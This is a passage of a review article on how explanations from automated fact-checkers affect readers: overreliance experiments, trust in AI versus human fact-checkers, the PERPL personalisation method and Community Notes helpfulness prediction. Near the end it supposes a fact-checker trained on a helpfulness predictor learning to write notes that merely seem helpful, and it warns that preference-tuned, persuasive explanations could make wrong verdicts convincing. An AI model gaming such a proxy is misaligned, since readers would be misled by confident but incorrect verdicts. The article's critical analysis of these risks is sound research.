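People could tell correct verdicts from wrong ones to some extent, since they used the correct ones about twice as often. But they still accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts and sent back more than a quarter of the correct ones for unnecessary research.

The type of explanation made no detectable difference. All three groups made the better choice between 68% and 70% of the time, if that means using a correct verdict and researching a wrong one. Warren and colleagues had expected explanations of uncertainty to reduce overreliance. People who saw these explanations accepted the fewest wrong verdicts, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers recruited enough people to detect a medium-sized effect, so they may have missed a small one.

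Participants still thought both kinds of written explanation were more helpful than the bare sentence. Some said the explanations summarised the evidence well or helped them spot errors in the AI's logic. Others found the explanations of uncertainty hard to follow, and one called the AI "very contradictory and confused". Participants also rated explanations as more useful when the verdict was correct, which suggests they had some sense of when the system was wrong.

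The certainty score misled people. They used 62.6% of verdicts with high scores and 46.5% of those with low scores, although in this experiment the score was unrelated to whether a verdict was correct. Participants couldn't have known this, because the instructions described the score as the system's confidence that its verdict was right. A real system's score may be more informative, but its designers would need to test that before showing the score to readers.

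### Evidence as the main source

Participants said they had used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source. The explanation came next, followed by the verdict (41.1%), the certainty score (31.0%) and their own knowledge (20.3%). They could choose several sources for each decision. These figures are self-reported, but the record of what participants opened supports them, since only three of the 208 never opened a document.

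Of the people who had a written explanation, 55% or 57% opened everything, compared with 83% of those who had none. Warren and colleagues suggest that the explanation, sometimes with a single document, often gave people enough to decide. Opening less did no measurable harm here, but it could when an explanation leaves out the important part, as the justification for the tea-bag verdict did.

Sun's thesis, which reprints the published version of the study, adds that people followed the system in 50% of decisions where they used the evidence and 64% of those where they didn't. Reading the evidence may make people more critical, or people may look at the evidence when they already doubt the verdict. One participant's comment fits the second explanation: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The percentages also combine correct and wrong verdicts, so they can't show whether people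 who used the evidence made better decisions or were just more cautious.

The reported results on trust contain an error. After the experiment, participants rated their trust in the system on a scale from 10 to 50. Across all participants, those who trusted the system more also followed it more often (correlation 0.43). Yet the reported correlation within each of the three groups is negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Three negative correlations can combine into a positive one only if the groups differ a lot in both their trust and how often they followed the system. Average trust varied little between these groups, from 32.0 to 33.9, so at least some of the signs must be wrong. The same signs appear in the January 2026 preprint and the thesis.

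The positive correlation is more plausible and fits what participants wrote. Even if it is right, it doesn't show that trust caused people to follow the system, because they rated their trust after making all their decisions. The thesis is also inconsistent when it compares decisions with and without evidence. It states that people found explanations less useful when they used the evidence, but it gives averages of 5.36 with the evidence and 4.73 without.

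### What the experiment could not test

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence allowed people to evaluate the system well whichever explanation they saw. But every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much difference it made. A fourth group given a verdict and a justification but no documents would have tested this. If that group had accepted many more wrong verdicts than the others, it would show that the evidence helped people catch them.

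Comparing the result with earlier experiments doesn't settle the question either. Explanations caused overreliance in Si and colleagues' experiment but not in Copenhagen, where participants could read the evidence. Access to evidence may not account for the difference, because Si and colleagues also gave one group both passages and an explanation, and that group judged only 43% of claims correctly when the explanation was wrong. The Copenhagen documents were much shorter, and the explanations quoted them, which made comparison easier. The researchers had also edited the explanations for length and consistency. Any of these differences could matter as much as the presence of evidence.

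The researchers left out the sources' names so that people's opinions of a publisher wouldn't affect the results, and they told participants to assume that all the evidence was reasonably reliable. Many participants disliked this, and some tried to judge a source's quality from its style. They tended to trust passages with statistics, although they couldn't tell where the numbers came from.

Participants could sometimes identify a source even though its name was hidden. Both documents for the tea-bag claim were marketing text from companies that sell plastic-free tea bags, and the text named the companies. Outside the experiment, a reader would have had good reason to discount their warnings about other brands. But participants had instructions to treat the documents as reliable, which removed one of the best ways to notice that something was wrong.

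The choice between using a verdict and doing more research was also artificial, because participants who chose research didn't have to do any. On social media, a reader who doubts a verdict will usually scroll on, and may or may not believe the claim afterwards. The share of wrong verdicts was high too, at half, compared with about a quarter for the SkillCheck agent. Readers may be less watchful when errors are rarer.

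Each combination of certainty and correctness included only two claims, so a different pair might have given different results. For example, the windmill claim depends on missing context, while the hotel claim is an invention, described in the evidence as "not actually real". An explanation could be useful for the first kind of claim and unnecessary for the second, but eight claims are too few to find out.

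### How often people open the evidence

Evidence can help only if people look at it, and how often they do varies widely with the setting. Warren and colleagues describe two experiments by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which an AI system's answers came with links to outside pages. In the 2025 experiment, people clicked on at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time, and in the 2024 experiment, the rate was about 7% even for questions about health.

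The Copenhagen figure of 64% uses a much stricter standard, counting only people who opened both documents for all eight claims, so the real gap between the experiments is even larger than the difference in percentages. The gap probably has several causes. The Copenhagen documents were short extracts that opened beside the verdict, while a link takes people to another page where they have to find the relevant part. Participants were also doing a paid, timed task about checking claims, and the written explanations referred to the documents by number.

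We can learn little from other experiments about how often people would choose to open evidence. Irons and colleagues put the supporting material behind a button but excluded people who had repeatedly failed to open it. This was sensible for comparing the materials, but it removed the readers who don't check. Si and colleagues displayed the passages directly. Their participants took 2.7 minutes per claim with the passages and an explanation, and one minute with the explanation alone, so they did read at least some of the passages.

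These findings suggest that an automated fact-checker should put the decisive sentence next to the verdict instead of relying on a link. For the windmill claim, that would be the line about good sites. Readers may not ask for this design. One participant in Lim's experiment wanted "something small but eye catching" with a link to the explanation, an arrangement that people in Kim's experiments mostly ignored.

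Source links may help readers even if they never click on them. In Kim's 2025 experiment, people who saw sources were less likely to accept wrong answers. Warren and colleagues point out that the researchers chose the sources for their quality, so the names alone may have given people useful information. A system that lists impressive sources for a wrong verdict could make readers more likely to accept it.

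### Belief after the experiment

All these experiments measured what people decided within minutes of reading an explanation, and none tested their beliefs again later, so they can't show whether an explanation corrects a false belief for longer than a label does. The closest evidence comes from corrections written by people. The vaccine facts tested by Ecker and colleagues, for example, lost most of their advantage over a bare label within a week.

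Some automated explanations are wrong, and someone who accepts a mistaken verdict about tea bags may remember the conclusion long after forgetting that it came from software. Researchers could test this by giving people correct and incorrect verdicts, with and without explanations and evidence, and asking about the same claims a week or a month later.

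## Do different readers need different explanations?

An American reading a fact-check about Lindsey Graham probably knows that Graham is a senator, while a reader in Kenya may not. An epidemiologist can judge a vaccine statistic that most people have to take on trust. Professional fact-checkers want search terms and primary sources that would bore many of their readers. These people seem to need different explanations, but researchers know much more about what readers like and trust than about which explanation helps which reader.

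### Journalists and lay readers

Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, tested 27 journalists and 406 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Each participant judged eight news items, first alone and then with a truthfulness score from a simulated AI system. The score was wrong for two of the eight. One group saw only the score. A second also saw highlighted passages and a readability rating, and a third saw a free-text explanation instead. People wrote these explanations to represent what a very good system might one day produce.

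Crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% alone to 82% with the AI. Journalists' accuracy rose from 88% to 89%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI was 75% accurate, so it could do little to help journalists, who already got about seven of the eight items right without it.

Those figures combine all three groups, so they reflect the effect of the AI's help, not of the explanations. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that free text brought crowdworkers close to the journalists' level, because the gap between them was significant with highlights (p = 0.02) but not with free text (p = 0.32). But the gap wasn't significant with the score alone either (p = 0.06), and only about ten journalists saw free text. Comparing crowdworkers who had an explanation with those who had none would have been a more direct test.

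Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025) appear to reanalyse the same experiment in *Beyond Transparency* and are more cautious. They find that explanations did not consistently improve performance. Median accuracy was highest with free text, but results also varied more from person to person.

Both groups judged the two wrongly scored items less accurately after seeing the AI's score, although the researchers had chosen items that were clearly true or clearly false. Journalists followed the wrong scores much less than crowdworkers. The 2024 paper attributes this difference to media literacy, but participants rated their own media literacy, and the reported averages were almost the same (5.73 for crowdworkers and 5.67 for journalists). Journalists' experience of checking stories seems a better explanation.

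This is thin evidence for designing separate systems for professionals and the public. In November 2026, Sun still listed studies of users with different expertise as future work. *Explainable and Robust Automatic Fact Checking*, CORDIS's report on an EU-funded project, also calls for research on users other than professional fact-checkers.

### Trust in AI and human fact-checkers

Readers also differ in what they assume about machines. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, studied this in an experiment led by researchers at Penn State University. They showed 291 American adults six headlines in simulated social media posts. Participants saw fact-checks from either an AI system or human fact-checkers, with one of three approaches to explanation:

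- **Evidence-based:** the label "false" came with a reference to information that contradicted the post.
- **Feature-based:** the fact-check pointed to suspicious wording or unusual phrasing.
- **Black box:** the fact-check gave no reason.

Participants trusted the AI and the human fact-checkers about equally. In *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, McVerry (2026) reports that the researchers attribute this to two beliefs about machines that cancelled out: that they are more objective and precise than people, and that they lack human judgement. The experiment could also have missed a small difference, since only about 145 people saw each kind of fact-checker.

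Evidence-based fact-checks were more likely to bring the second belief to mind, perhaps because weighing evidence seems like a job for a person. But participants also understood them better than feature-based ones. It would be a mistake for a designer to leave out evidence just to maximise trust, because odd phrasing is a poor reason to call a claim false. Most of the wording in the windmill meme, for example, is a genuine quotation.

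Other experiments comparing AI and human fact-checkers have had different results. In *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI* (Zhang, Fang and Pan, 2026), 480 participants rated AI fact-checks lower in quality than human ones. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes American and British experiments in which AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and relied more on the reputation of the news source. These results don't necessarily conflict, since people can rate a fact-check lower and still change their minds.

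None of these measures is the same as accuracy. Trust is an attitude towards the fact-checker, and it helps readers only when the verdict is right. Lower belief in false news is an incomplete measure of good judgement, because a reader who disbelieved everything, including true news, would score well on it.

Schmitt's experiment shows that explanations can raise trust in a system without making it more accurate. All three versions of the system gave the same scores, including the same two errors, yet crowdworkers trusted the versions with explanations more. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), a language model identified 90% of false headlines, but readers who saw its verdicts became no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

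Liao hopes explanations will help people calibrate their trust, that is, to trust a system more when it deserves more trust. Only a test that includes wrong verdicts could show whether explanations do this.

### Rewriting an explanation for each reader

A system could keep the same verdict and change only how it explains it. Wen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Readers*, trained a small language model to do this. Their method, PERPL, takes a claim, its verdict, the evidence, an existing explanation and a profile of the reader, and rewrites the explanation to suit that profile. It starts from four styles. For the windmill meme, they might look like this:

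| Style | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Direct | False. A windmill at a good site repays the energy used to build it within three years. |
| Evidence-led | The original passage gives a payback of three years or less at a good site. The meme quotes only the part about poor sites. |
| Reasoning-led | The quoted words concern poor sites, so they can't show that windmills in general never repay the energy used to build them. |
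| Plain-language | A windmill in a good spot soon makes up for the energy it took to build. The meme leaves that out. |

People often find it easier to choose between two texts than to describe what they want, so PERPL learns from comparisons. Wen and colleagues used a language model to play the readers. They gave it profiles that combined age, gender, education, news habits, interests, and measures of how far someone relies on deliberation, intuition and open-minded thinking. Training works as follows:

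1. A model writes an explanation in each style, and another model checks them for accuracy and style.
2. The simulated reader picks a favourite four times, with the explanations in a different order each time. A choice counts only if it wins at least three times and also beats the original explanation.
3. The program looks for pairs of readers with opposite preferences, where one prefers explanation A to B and the other prefers B to A.
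4. The rewriter trains on the favourites and then on these opposite pairs.
5. It writes new explanations of its own, the simulated reader compares them, and the rewriter trains on the results.

The opposite pairs matter because a reader may choose an explanation simply for being better written. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β[Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)])

Here Δ measures how much more likely the rewriter is to produce an explanation than a frozen copy of itself from before this stage. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly differences count. At first both Δs are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred explanation becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The two explanations swap places for the other reader in the pair, so the rewriter has to use the profile to lower the loss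 for both readers and can't just favour the better-written explanation every time.

In step 5, each new explanation gets a Borda score, which is its average result against the others. A win counts as 1, a loss as −1, and a split decision as 0, so an explanation that beats three others and splits with a fourth scores 0.75. The rewriter learns from up to two high-scoring explanations for each reader.

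### Does the rewriting preserve the verdict?

The accuracy check tests whether an explanation keeps the verdict's meaning, whether the evidence supports its factual statements, and whether it overstates the evidence. The model that writes the four styles also has instructions to preserve important uncertainty and qualifications. If an explanation fails, the model can revise it up to twice, and the researchers drop the claim unless all four styles pass.

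In the final test, PERPL rewrote the explanation of each of 271 claims for ten reader profiles. Three language models judged whether each rewrite was accurate and, role-playing the reader, whether they preferred it to the original. The last column gives the share of rewrites judged both accurate and preferable to the original, averaged over the three models.

| Rewriter | Passed the accuracy check | Passed and beat the original |
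|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, without PERPL's training | 74.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.2% | 69.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.1% | 85.1% |
| PERPL (trained from Qwen3.5-4B) | 95.8% | 86.2% |

PERPL came impressively close to GPT-6 Astra for such a small model, but about one in 24 of its rewrites failed the accuracy check, compared with about one in 100 of Astra's. For fact-checking, that difference probably matters more than a one-point lead in the last column.

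The rewriter did use the profiles. Judges compared a rewrite for the right profile with one for a randomly chosen wrong profile. They preferred the right one in 41% to 56% of cases and the wrong one in 13% to 21%, and had no consistent preference in the rest, about a third.

The test provides little evidence about whether rewritten explanations preserve uncertainty, because Wen and colleagues used only claims with a clear verdict of "supported" or "refuted". They left out ambiguous claims and those with insufficient evidence, for which a careless rewrite could do the most damage. The direct explanation of the windmill meme above, for instance, is accurate but doesn't mention that a windmill at a poor site might never generate as much energy as it took to build.

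The profiles also omit some of the information that should matter most, such as what the reader already knows or believes about the claim. They record education and interests but not political views, although the Colorado experiments suggest that political views affect how people respond to fact-checks.

### The explanation a reader likes and the one that helps

One of Wen's examples is the false claim that carbon dioxide isn't a problem because plants on land and in the ocean can absorb it all. Two simulated readers who like to deliberate received explanations that distinguished the existence of plants from how fast they absorb carbon dioxide. These explanations also included the caveat that the evidence did not measure how much plants can absorb in total. A third simulated reader, who had a postgraduate degree but didn't much like to deliberate, received a 19-word explanation that gave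 the verdict and one reason.

The reader least inclined to question a verdict may well prefer the short explanation, which is fine when the verdict is right. If the verdict were wrong, that reader would also have the least information with which to question it. Training a system only on preferences does not discourage this, because nobody in the training process has to find an error.

Experiments suggest that people can find explanations useful even when the explanations don't help them perform better. Journalists in Schmitt's experiment rated the versions with explanations as significantly more useful, although their accuracy hardly changed. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people found AI explanations the most useful kind of help but caught the fewest wrong answers with them. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) studied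 a related task and found that users thought LIME's highlights were the most useful explanations, but the highlights made them worse at predicting the detector's decisions.

Readers can also benefit from the explanations they prefer. Wen and colleagues mention earlier work in which real participants preferred explanations that appealed to their existing beliefs and values, and identified misinformation more accurately with them. But appealing to readers' values is a way of persuading them, so it could also make a wrong verdict more convincing. The research group ROC HCI had GPT-4o mini rate the persuasiveness of its personalised corrections. They averaged 3.99 out of 5, but that score doesn't measure whether the corrections helped anyone judge a claim more accurately.

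Wen and colleagues plan to collect preferences from real people. It would be more useful to show readers both correct and wrong verdicts, explained in the style they prefer and in another style, and count the errors they catch. Until someone does this, it would be safer to give everyone the same verdict, decisive evidence and main qualification, and let readers open more detail or a simpler version. A shared explanation also makes the fact-checker easier to hold to account, because if every reader sees different wording, few people will notice when one version leaves something out.

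### Predicting which notes people will find helpful

X's Community Notes programme does almost the opposite of personalising explanations, since it shows a note only if people with differing views rate it helpful. Those ratings can take hours or days to arrive. Xing and colleagues trained models on COMMUNITYNOTES, their collection of posts and notes, to predict from the text of a post and its note whether people will rate the note helpful, and why.

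The 104,966 posts date from January 2021 to December 2024, and 58,569 of them are in English. About 64% of the posts have only helpful notes, 31% have only unhelpful ones, and the rest have both. Raters choose from a fixed list of eight reasons for calling a note helpful and ten for calling it unhelpful.

Trained models predicted helpfulness with F1 scores of 0.87 to 0.93, but a program that called every note helpful might score around 0.8. Predicting the reasons was harder, and no model scored above 0.70. X doesn't define the reasons clearly, so the researchers had GPT-4o write definitions from examples and used another program to refine them. These definitions improved the scores of a Llama 3.1 8B model that had not been trained on the task from 0.13 to 0.34 on reasons and from 0.64 to 0.79 on helpfulness. For models trained on the task, they added only about 0.01.

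Xing and colleagues left out notes that still needed more ratings. A prediction would be most useful for those notes, but they are probably harder to predict because raters haven't settled on an answer.

A helpfulness rating doesn't establish that a note is true. The models take the post and the note as input but don't check the sources, so they learn what well-liked notes tend to look like. A clear, relevant note with an invented statistic could score highly. The ratings also come from people who chose to take part in the programme, and don't show whether reading a note helped anyone judge the post more accurately. Combining the ratings into one result hides any differences between readers.

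Xing and colleagues acknowledge that ratings may reflect social, cultural and political biases, and warn against using the predictions to moderate posts automatically. A predictor could reasonably help raters decide which notes to look at first. Training an automated fact-checker to score well on one would be risky, because the system would learn to write notes that seem helpful whether or not they are correct.

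### Who is missing

Most of these findings come from narrow groups of readers. Lim and Liao's team recruited Americans, and the 208 people in Warren and colleagues' experiment were native English speakers. In Schmitt's experiment, more than half the participants had a university degree and fewer than one in ten were over 50. In *How do different explanation presentation strategies of feature and data attribution techniques*, Singh (2023) tested 20 students at one Dutch university and excluded anyone who was colour-blind, although some of the explanations used red and green highlights.

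Studies that cover more countries or languages are small or address only part of the problem. *How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?* (2026) compared reactions to AI fact-checkers from the United States and China, with 139 responses. COMMUNITYNOTES includes many languages, but more than three-quarters of its notes are in English, Japanese or Spanish. Xing and colleagues tested their reason definitions only in English.

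Simulated readers are unlikely to fill this gap. Wen's profiles don't include a country or a language, and all the claims were in English. Researchers could prompt a model to respond as a farmer in rural India, but the result would be a guess at how such a person reads a fact-check. The model was probably trained on much less text by people like this farmer than by Americans. Researchers would need answers from real farmers to check the guess's accuracy.

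Readers in other countries may need different context as well as different wording. They may not know what PolitiFact is, which government agency publishes reliable figures, or how American law differs from their own. Many also can't read the evidence in its original language. If an explanation in Swahili links to an English report, readers who don't know English have to trust the system's account of that report, so the system should at least translate the decisive passage and show it beside the original.
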